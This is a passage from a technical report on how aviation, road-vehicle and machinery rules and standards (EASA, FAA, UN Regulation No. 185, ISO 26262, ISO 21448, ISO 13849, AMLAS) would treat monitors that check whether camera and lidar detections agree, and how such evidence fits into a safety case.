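| Other processing errors | 145 m |

The total is 367 metres, which leaves almost 100 metres to spare. This total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which assumes that the errors are independent. If all six reached their limits in the same direction at once, they would add up to 846 metres, and the check would reject a correct broadcast.

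An assessor can question every line of this table. Nobody can yet write such a table for a camera's neural network, because there is no list of the causes of its position error with a known limit for each.

Even in this check, the two altitudes usually come from the same instrument on the other aircraft, because active surveillance receives a barometric altitude in the reply rather than measuring altitude itself. If the instrument is wrong, the broadcast altitude and the reply altitude will be wrong by the same amount and the check will pass.

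### Severity determines the rigour

Aviation authorities require more evidence for a function when its failure could do more harm. Engineers assign each function a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Air taxis in the strictest European category, like airliners, must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

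The levels differ in how much developers have to prove. Torens and colleagues list which objectives apply at each level under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. At level D, developers have to write high-level requirements. At level C, they also have to write detailed low-level requirements and trace the code to them. At levels B and A, they also have to show that the low-level requirements and the code are verifiable.

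A monitor can reduce the level required of the function it supervises, but the monitor must meet the highest level the function would have needed. Otherwise nobody would have to produce the difficult evidence. If a failure of the function could destroy the aircraft and only the monitor prevents that, a fault in the monitor is just as serious. Torens and colleagues cite a design for recognising runway signs in which a level C monitor supervises two different level D components.

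Under this rule, a consistency monitor's comparison step can meet level A because it is ordinary code, but the safety argument also depends on the second sensor's network, which has to detect what the first sensor's network misses. Aviation standards let different redundant components meet the requirement together, each at a lower level, if the designers deal with common-cause failures. That condition is hard to meet when both detectors miss the same object near the car 1.8 times as often as they would by chance.

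The argument would be easier to make if the second channel had no trained network. Active surveillance and the classical lidar algorithm in *Synergistic Simplex* are two such channels.

### Certifying the monitor's own code

Torens and colleagues examined whether existing software rules could cover the monitor for an air taxi. They wrote its requirements in RTLola, a formal language for checks on streams of sensor data. Each requirement starts as an ordinary sentence with a unique number. An engineer translates the sentence into an RTLola formula, and a compiler turns the formula into readable program code, with the number and the formula included as comments. The compiler also calculates in advance how much memory the monitor needs.

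The study goes through 16 objectives of DO-178C and argues that this process meets most of them automatically. For example, the formal language rules out ambiguous requirements, and the comments make every piece of code traceable.

The study's own example shows the limits of that argument. One requirement limits the error in direction, and the limit depends on distance. As printed, the RTLola version raises its alarm when the error is within the limit instead of above it. It also has no input from active surveillance, so it can't compare the two sensors and instead checks an expected error calculated from the distance. The formula in the generated code differs from the one in the comment directly above it because two pairs of brackets are missing.

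These are probably mistakes in preparing an illustration, and the comments make the last one easy to find. But the monitor would still be wrong, even though every line is traceable. A formal language can make a requirement precise, but it doesn't ensure that the requirement is correct, so people still have to review the translation and test the result.

Torens and colleagues did not examine how to certify the switch that acts on the monitor's verdict or how to qualify the compiler as a trusted tool, and left both to future work. Qualifying the compiler could reduce the amount of code that people have to review. Their design relies on the pilot as its fallback, so it does not show what a pilotless air taxi would need.

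Later work has not closed these gaps. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Run-time monitoring, formal verification and restrictions on the system's design each meet only some of the objectives.

### EASA's proposal and its concept paper

Unlike the monitor's code, the trained networks have no established standard. EASA is writing rules for them, but most of the detailed text is still guidance or a proposal.

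The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, but only a few of its articles apply directly to products in some regulated sectors, including civil aviation, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The requirements have to be applied to aircraft through aviation law, so EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also contains acceptable means of compliance and guidance, according to the Czech aviation authority's announcement, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

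In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the proposal's main topics, including the classification of AI systems, their operational domain, risk assessment and human-centred design.

Much of the technical detail comes from an earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. EASA published its second issue in March 2024. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. It is not definitive guidance, according to EASA, but EASA may refer to it when setting conditions for an individual certification project. A manufacturer could therefore face these objectives before they become law.

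Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the main objectives in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds detail on the operational design domain.

| Subject | What the concept paper asks for | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Evidence that the data and the verification leave no gaps in the domain | DM-08, LM-16 |
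| Data | Defined and verified quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels | DM-07, DM-08 |
| Performance | Suitable measures, tested on independent data that reflect operation | LM-02, LM-05 |
| Generalisation | Numerical bounds on how well the model will handle new inputs | LM-04 |
| Installation | Evidence that converting the trained model for the aircraft does not degrade it | LM-06 |

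The concept paper also calls for the system to be robust to noise, small input changes and abnormal situations. During operation, the system should check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain and its outputs within specified limits. It should also record data so that the manufacturer can monitor safety in service and investigators can reconstruct accidents.

None of these objectives requires a check that two sensors agree, and EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 does not mention one either. The check on inputs is closer to a test of whether the input is familiar. A manufacturer could still offer a consistency monitor to meet the general objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance.

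The objective on the operational design domain would be especially hard for such a monitor to meet. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 cells. If engineers want 95% confidence that the two sensors jointly miss fewer than 1% of the objects in each cell, they need about 300 independent objects per cell without a joint miss. That comes to almost 18 million labelled objects, about 44 times as many as Cao and colleagues analysed. Engineers would have to merge cells or show that many combinations can't occur, and justify each decision.

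EASA also limits which functions may use machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only components trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. It does not let manufacturers lower a trained component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system. That wording does not rule out a lower level based on an independent monitor, but the manufacturer would have to prove that the monitor is independent.

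In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. A pilotless air taxi would count as advanced automation, so the guidance for it is still only a draft.

NPA 2025-07 is the first step. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by September. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month listed the agency's recent work on AI, including NPA 2025-07 and the third issue of the concept paper, but no second proposal. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency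 as still moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

### A joint standard still in draft

Authorities usually leave the technical detail to industry standards and accept those standards as a way of complying with their rules. DO-178C became the usual standard for airborne software in both the United States and Europe. For machine learning, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983.

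The standard is late. In August 2025, the committee told the FAA it was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. A supporting report and a collection of use cases are due in June 2027.

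The first edition of the standard will cover components up to level C that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. Developers can't use it for components that require level A or B under the safety analysis. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

Under the committee's principles, a deployed model counts as software that is either correct or incorrect, and the standard defines correctness by performance thresholds. A detector that misses some pedestrians can therefore count as correct if its error stays within the permitted limit. The rest of the system then has to handle the pedestrians the detector misses, and a monitor would help with that.

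The committee also treats sensor failures as random hardware failures. This suits a lidar that breaks down, but not fog, where the camera and the lidar both work as designed and both networks miss the same car. Engineers would have to analyse such shared causes separately to justify relying on agreement between the networks.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not published a comparable set of objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the existing certification process and adds new methods only where that process clearly falls short. The FAA wants to begin with less critical functions and models that stop learning before deployment. For each project, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper.

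The main example so far is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it because an error would do little harm. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company described the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how this evidence could meet the rules. (Cofer works for Collins.) The example shows that the process can work for a trained component, but it involves neither perception nor a monitor that has to prevent an accident.

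The FAA also objects to an emphasis in the draft of ED-324. In its view, the standard concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. It has described six properties for which it expects measurable requirements and evidence:

- how precisely the model's output matches the expected output
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error in use
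- the statistical confidence in the output
- how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This approach fits a consistency monitor fairly well, because engineers can measure the monitor's missed-detection and false-alarm rates only on the finished system, with the networks that will fly. This dependence on the networks also makes updates laborious, since retraining either one could change which objects both miss, even if the monitor's code stays the same.

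Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, warn that manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice if the authorities do not agree on a common process. They suggest joint pilot projects in which EASA and the FAA would assess the same application.

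## What do authorities for road vehicles and factory machines ask for?

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive without a human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-driving safety, calls the rules technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). They leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer, so a manufacturer that wants credit for a consistency monitor has to argue for it.

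The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which national authorities approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and countries use the regulation as a model for their own law. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the new rules don't cover assisted driving, where a person remains the driver.

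Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect sooner, within about a month.

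### Evidence instead of pass marks

The rules have four main parts. The last column of this table applies them to a consistency monitor and is not part of the rules.

| Part | What the manufacturer has to do | Possible use for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run an audited process for handling risk over the system's whole life | Control changes to networks, calibration and tolerances |
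| Testing | Test in simulation, on a track and on roads, and show that the tests are credible | Provoke disagreements in simulation and repeat some on a track |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Support a claim about undetected perception errors |
| Monitoring after deployment | Watch performance and report specified occurrences | Count alarms and investigate their causes |

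Alvarez's *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that audits of the management system must be independent. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) says that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also says that the rules emphasize the safety case instead of a single performance metric.

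As a general benchmark, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance treats this as a general concept and expects manufacturers to explain how they apply it, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Because the benchmark applies to the vehicle's driving as a whole, a monitor that caught every error could still make it harder to meet if frequent false alarms caused needless emergency stops. Comparing outcomes with and without the monitor, as Guerin and colleagues propose, would fit this benchmark better than measuring error rates per frame.

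### Does a disagreement count as a fault?

A separate guidance document explains how to apply the rules in normal, critical and failure situations, without adding requirements. It is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date it could be adopted.

If the system can't continue safely, it has to reach a "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* expects this to mean a complete stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. A British paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises lists the reasons for such a stop: collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain, and a user who fails to take over.

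Disagreement between two working sensors is not on that list. If fog causes the disagreement, the manufacturer could classify it as leaving the operational design domain. If a knock has turned the lidar, the disagreement comes from a fault. But if the camera fails to detect a pedestrian in ordinary weather, the hardware is intact and the car is inside its domain, so neither reason clearly applies. The safety case would have to define when such a disagreement triggers the fallback, because the car can't wait for someone to find the cause.

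The guidance on testing the fallback is also qualitative. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that "sufficient" testing should refer to the scope of the tests, and that the manufacturer should explain its choice of scenarios and their number. The revision removed references to user numbers and statistical methods for choosing a sample size (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An assessor can select further scenarios from the safety case, inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and may run them in simulation. The assessor could therefore try low sun or a misaligned lidar, but a few such tests can't establish how often the monitor fails.

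The drafters have not settled where a vehicle should stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a system should aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the system has a user who could take over. In September, Canada suggested listing the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as examples of where a vehicle might stop. In July, the working group had postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision. Until the group settles that question, a car that stops in a motorway lane because of a false alarm could count as having completed its fallback correctly.

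### Monitoring what nobody noticed

After deployment, a manufacturer has to judge whether a weakness in perception is an unreasonable risk. An SAE proposal (also in the records of GlobalAutoRegs) would base that judgement on how often the weakness occurs and how severe its effects are. Frequency is harder to measure, because a pedestrian the system misses does not appear in its list of detected objects.

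The European Commission has studied indicators that could warn of danger before anyone is hurt. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. These indicators work only for detected road users. If a car computes them from its own object list, a near miss with a pedestrian it overlooked doesn't appear in the statistics.

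Comparing sensors would fill part of this gap, since it reveals many objects that one sensor missed. A rise in camera–lidar disagreements after a software update could alert the manufacturer that the new network misses more pedestrians. But the network could also be detecting pedestrians that the lidar misses, so someone would have to examine the recordings.

Systems in which a single network does everything from perception to driving decisions may have no separate object lists to compare. Japan has proposed that the UN group first identify the issues with these systems, such as the difficulty of finding out why one crashed, and then consider changes to the rules. The mandate for the group's second phase sets a January 2029 deadline for draft amendments.

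### Approval before sale and self-certification

Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority assesses the management system and safety case and checks the manufacturer's claims with further tests. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the authority's approval. The European Union has its own approval rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks.

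In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls after cars are sold. The global regulation doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing why if it finds that it can't.

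The US industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported the global regulation but objected that much of it does not suit self-certification. US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine whether it complies. The phrase "competent and careful" has no agreed baseline. The draft also contained an absolute rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions. In the group's view, this rule does not account for obscured sensors or the physics of stopping. The group objected to safety cases mainly because they regulate a company's internal processes and depend on the reviewer's judgement.

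Replacing a safety case with objective tests would lose the part that matters most for rare errors, even though a safety case has no simple pass mark. A US standard could, for example, require testers to cover the camera, place a pedestrian dummy in the road and check whether the car stops. That test would be repeatable, and a manufacturer could certify the result. It would show that the lidar, the alarm and the brakes work together, but it would not measure how often the camera and the lidar miss the same pedestrian.

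NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Proposed chapters cover safety cases, safety management systems and testing, and the agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

### China's mandatory standard

China is making its own rules for automated driving compulsory. Its industry ministry has proposed a standard whose title translates as "Safety requirements for automated driving systems". The standard covers level 3, where the car drives but a person must take over on request, and level 4, where the car must reach safety without anyone taking over. GlobalAutoRegs records that China's delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

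The standard's reported start date is 1 July 2027. *新国标对L3和L4级自动驾驶车辆分别提出了哪些硬件冗余要求？*, from the car column 汽车显微镜 (2026), reports that the standard does not mention lidar or radar and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must submit a safety case and show that the system is at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver.

Unlike the UN rules, the standard reportedly sets minimum detection distances. The system has to detect what is ahead from at least 130 metres away at 120 kilometres per hour, and from at least 50 metres away at 60 kilometres per hour. It also has to cover at least 9 metres on either side of the car's centre line.

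These distances limit how long a monitor can take. A car braking from 120 kilometres per hour at 6 metres per second squared needs about 93 metres to stop. If it detects an obstacle at 130 metres, it has 37 metres left, or 1.1 seconds, for all processing and waiting. A rule that requires half a second of disagreement would use almost half of that time.

A comparison also needs both sensors to reach far enough. The column puts the useful range of a camera's distance measurements at 50 to 80 metres and that of a typical lidar at 150 to 250 metres. A car could therefore meet the 130-metre requirement with its lidar while the comparison worked only up to 80 metres. If the car relied on the comparison to stop within 80 metres, it could drive at no more than about 100 kilometres per hour, assuming half a second of waiting and no other delay.

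汽车显微镜 argues that the standard makes several kinds of sensor unavoidable in practice. At level 3, the car must keep driving safely for at least ten seconds while the person takes over, and at 120 kilometres per hour it travels 333 metres in that time. Strong glare could disable cameras for that long, so the column concludes that a second kind of sensor is necessary. For level 4 it adds a third kind, because rain can degrade both the camera and the lidar at the moment the lidar breaks down.

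This is an engineering argument, not a requirement, and it is about keeping the car moving. A second sensor can take over from a blinded camera even if their outputs have never been compared, so a car with three kinds of sensor might still have no consistency monitor.

### Malfunctions and limitations

Manufacturers usually build their evidence on industry standards, which divide the problem by cause:

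| Standard | Main subject | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A damaged memory chip deletes the pedestrian from the camera's object list |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from an inadequate specification or insufficient performance, without a malfunction | An intact camera and its network miss the pedestrian in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training data contain too few pedestrians in low sun |
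| UL 4600 | Topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover | The argument claims, without evidence, that low sun affects only one sensor |

ISO 26262 assigns each safety goal a level from A to D, based on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could control it. Higher levels require more rigorous development and stronger protection against hardware faults. The introduction to ISO 21448 by ISO (2022) explains that an acceptable level of safety also requires controlling hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned.

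Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones. A consistency monitor can help them search by recording scenes in which the sensors disagree.

A disagreement between two working sensors therefore falls mainly under ISO 21448. But the alarm alone does not show whether both sensors are working, so engineers have to analyse the monitor under both standards. They use ISO 26262 for faults in the monitor's code and hardware, and ISO 21448 for dangerous errors that the monitor can't detect even when it works correctly.

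The division also affects claims about redundancy. ISO 26262 lets two sufficiently independent channels share a demanding safety requirement, with each developed to a lower level. But the analysis of their independence covers only faults that could disable both. Like the draft aviation standard, it leaves out fog, which isn't a fault. A manufacturer that relied on this analysis alone could receive credit for independence that the perception system doesn't have.

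ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, connects the two ISO standards to the development of trained components, including their requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. UL 4600 lists what a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a particular design or test. Neither document gives a universal tolerance for disagreement between two sensors or an acceptable rate of missed detections.

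BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers design, verification, validation and work after deployment for level 3 and 4 systems. It exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published.

### Driving with cameras alone

Technology-neutral rules do not specify which sensors a vehicle must use, and manufacturers disagree on the choice. Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, writes that neither approach yet recognises unusual scenarios reliably.

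Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. There is evidence that added sensors can do harm, such as the effects of outdated images at Zoox and of a misaligned lidar in the Apollo simulations, and neither problem can occur in a car without lidar.

Those failures happened in systems that merged the data without checking it first, so they are also a reason to use a monitor. Removing the lidar removes the conflict but not the camera errors that the lidar would have exposed.

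The check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that camera perception makes one dangerous error in 100,000 hours and a monitor catches every one. Suppose also that harmless disagreements trigger an emergency stop every ten hours, and that one in 10,000 of these stops leads to a collision. The false alarms then cause one collision in 100,000 hours, so the monitor could cause as much harm as it prevents. Braking gently at first, or using tolerances suited to each kind of object, would improve this trade-off. As camera perception gets better, the monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate to remain worthwhile.

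Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that people drive with only their eyes. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he said in 2026 that cameras alone could "approximately match" a human driver. The UN requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. A camera-only car could in principle be approved, but the manufacturer would have to show that it meets this standard and doesn't fall slightly short of it.

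A low rate of undetected misses is harder to demonstrate without a second type of sensor. A good second detector exposes about nine in ten of the pedestrians that the camera overlooks, even if its misses have a correlation of 0.1 with the camera's. To claim an equally low rate, a camera-only manufacturer has to achieve and demonstrate it with the cameras alone. However, it has no second network to validate, no calibration between different sensors to maintain and no tolerance to justify.

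A manufacturer can also fit lidar to its test cars but not to the cars it sells. It can then count the pedestrians that the cameras miss and include the result in the safety case. This provides evidence about the test drives, but a customer's car will have no lidar to trigger an alarm if it encounters a new kind of glare two years later. Overlapping cameras could still check each other for a dirty lens or an implausible distance, although low sun may blind all those that face it.

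### Performance levels for machines

Factories have a longer tradition of certified sensors that protect people from machinery. The main standard for the safety-related parts of a machine's controls, ISO 13849-1, uses five performance levels. Each sets a limit on how often the safety function may fail dangerously:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 |
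| b | 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Engineers choose the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. Level d is common for functions that stop industrial robots. The guarantee for Balakrishnan and colleagues' simulated factory allows three failed runs an hour, which is three million times looser than the limit for level d.

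The two figures measure different things, though. A performance level describes failures of the safety function's parts, such as a relay that sticks or a processor that stops, while the simulated factory's guarantee concerns wrong positions from a tag and a camera that are both working. A camera system could meet the hardware limit for level d and still fail to detect a kneeling worker.

ISO 13849-1 already gives credit for self-checking, based on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own checks detect. Coverage is low from 60% to below 90%, medium from 90% to below 99%, and high at 99% or more. In Cao and colleagues' recordings, the lidar detector found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed. If those misses were component failures, which they are not, comparing the two detectors would provide low diagnostic coverage.

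For designs with redundant channels, engineers also score their measures against common-cause failures and need at least 65 points out of 100. Using different technologies or physical principles earns 20 points. This rule is practical for relays and switches, because engineers know their shared causes of failure well. But a design with trained detectors can earn the 20 points by combining a camera and a lidar, even if nobody has measured how often both miss the same person.

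### Sensors that detect people

Established product standards cover light curtains and laser scanners, the usual means of detecting people near machines. The IEC 62998 documents cover newer sensors and combinations of sensors. Part 1, from 2019, is a technical specification for sensors that protect people, part 2 is a report with examples, and part 3 covers sensor technologies and algorithms.

Their approach suits a consistency monitor better than performance levels alone, because they also consider how dependably a sensor detects a person in conditions such as dust, changing light or rain. A manufacturer that combined a camera with ultra-wideband tags would have to examine the combination as well as each part. For example, if the camera detects a visitor who has no tag, the monitor should treat the missing tag as a disagreement and stop the robot. If the camera also fails, neither sensor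 detects the visitor and the robot keeps moving.

A certified sensor that needs no tag can provide the missing protection. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, June 2026) describes one that detects objects by sound. Darkness and glare don't affect sound, so such a sensor could be a useful second source beside a camera. A simpler option is to let only the certified sensor stop the machine and use the camera network just to plan the robot's work around people. The camera's mistakes would then only cause delays, provided the certified sensor covers every dangerous area.

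### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can still assess the conformity of most machines themselves and attach the CE mark, but they need a notified body for a short list of higher-risk products. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

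That list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It also includes machines that contain such a system, though the notified body then assesses only that system. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space and that people can correct it at all times. The system must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.

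The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term includes a network that no longer changes after training, the kind most perception systems use. The comparison step of a consistency monitor is ordinary code and would not qualify by itself. But if the robot relies on that code's comparison of two trained detectors to decide when to stop, the detectors are part of the safety function. The manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body whether the system qualifies before settling the design, because the answer determines whether the manufacturer may certify it on its own.

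## How does a monitor's evidence fit into a safety case?

None of the rules for aircraft, road vehicles or machines sets a general tolerance for disagreement between a camera and a lidar, or a permitted rate of missed detections. The manufacturer has to choose both and defend them in its safety case, where an assessor can follow the reasoning from the claim that the vehicle is safe down to individual test reports.

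### A method for trained components

One established way to build such an argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York developed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, revised it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) still lists it among the current methods. It has six stages:

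1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the trained component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure on the component's output.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and select one.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on its development.
6. Deploy the model and show that it still meets its requirements inside the vehicle.

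Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument. AMLAS supplies a template for each piece in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram for safety cases. Engineers divide a claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. They also record the context and assumptions each claim depends on, so an assessor can see what would make the claim fail.

An AMLAS safety argument covers one trained component. A car that compares camera and lidar detections needs one such argument for each network, plus further arguments for the monitor and the whole car. The 2021 guidance connects these arguments with the claims that the design includes enough monitoring to detect the wrong behaviour engineers have identified, and that the car responds acceptably.

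The guidance also notes that redundancy can reduce the burden on a trained component if the redundant components involve no machine learning. This would apply to a classical lidar algorithm, but not to a second neural network. A manufacturer that compares two networks has to provide evidence that they rarely make the same mistakes before it can claim this reduction.

### From the top claim to the evidence

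Suppose a driverless car operates on dry city streets by day at up to 50 kilometres per hour. Its monitor compares the camera's object list with the lidar's, and the car brakes if the two disagree about its path for half a second. The top claim is that perception errors do not create an unreasonable risk under these conditions. Three claims support it:

- The monitor raises an alarm for almost all dangerous perception errors.
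- The car responds in time, and its false alarms cause less harm than the monitor prevents.
- Both claims remain true as the car ages and its software changes.

The next table breaks these down further. Its third column lists what a rule or standard requires, and its fourth lists what engineers have to infer from how the monitor works.

| Claim | Evidence that would persuade an assessor | Demanded | Inferred |
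|---|---|---|---|
| The tolerance is safe | A calculation that leads from possible harm to a position error to the tolerance | Hazard analysis (ISO 26262, ISO 21448) | The tolerance itself |
| Tests cover the operational design domain | Counts of objects and joint misses in each situation | A search for hazardous scenarios (ISO 21448) | The number of objects needed per situation |
| The channels rarely fail together | A list of shared causes, and joint misses measured on the same objects | Analysis of faults that could disable both channels (ISO 26262) | Analysis of shared errors without a fault, as in fog |
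| Missed detections and false alarms are rare enough | Upper confidence limits on both rates | No specific rate | Both limits |
| The car reacts in time | Measured delay from the first wrong output to full braking | A fallback to a mitigated risk condition (UN Regulation No. 185) | The longest acceptable delay |
| The monitor's software is correct | Traceable requirements, code review, and tests with missing or outdated data | Development to the assigned safety level (ISO 26262) | The data faults to test |
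| Calibration and clocks stay accurate | Service records, and tests with a deliberately misaligned sensor | Monitoring after deployment (UN Regulation No. 185) | The specific checks and their limits |
| Updates do not invalidate the evidence | Version records and repeated tests | Risk management over the system's whole life (UN Regulation No. 185) | New measurements of joint misses after any retraining |

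Most of what is specific to a consistency monitor is in the table's column of inferred items, so a manufacturer could follow every standard listed and still have no figure for joint misses.

**Tolerance.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car can tolerate a sideways error of 80 centimetres before it might touch a pedestrian, and that the lidar's error $e$ is never more than 20 centimetres. Let $x$ be the pedestrian's true position, and $x_c$ and $x_l$ the positions from the camera and the lidar. While the two agree to within the tolerance $\tau$,

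$$|x_c - x| \le |x_c - x_l| + |x_l - x| \le \tau + e.$$

If the lidar's error is at most 20 centimetres and the monitor's tolerance is 60, the camera's error is at most 80 centimetres whenever the monitor raises no alarm. The calculation is easy to check, and its assumption about the lidar is explicit. If a shared calibration error shifts both positions by a metre, the monitor raises no alarm and the conclusion is wrong.

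Deriving what a network must achieve is harder. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, started from the requirement that a forceful collision between a robot arm and a worker be improbable. They could not derive definite performance requirements for the network from this at the outset, and recommend revising the requirements as development proceeds. An assessor should therefore expect the tolerance and the permitted miss rate to change during development, with a recorded reason for each change.

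Paterson and colleagues recommend verification data with a higher proportion of difficult cases than normal driving, such as partly hidden signs in fog. As with provoked errors, the failure rate in such data differs from the rate on the road, so engineers also need a separate sample of ordinary driving to estimate that rate.

The metrics used as evidence also have to be relevant to the safety requirements. In a presentation, the German rail project safe.trAIn (2025) set machine-learning metrics beside safety requirements and asked, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" A detector that finds 95% of pedestrians per frame may miss each one for a single frame now and then, which is mostly harmless, or miss one in twenty for several seconds. The assessor needs the rate of misses that last long enough to cause a collision.

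Herd and colleagues write that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required, and that safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. For example, inspection can establish that power supplies are separate, but the rate of joint misses must be quantified because the risk calculation depends on it directly.

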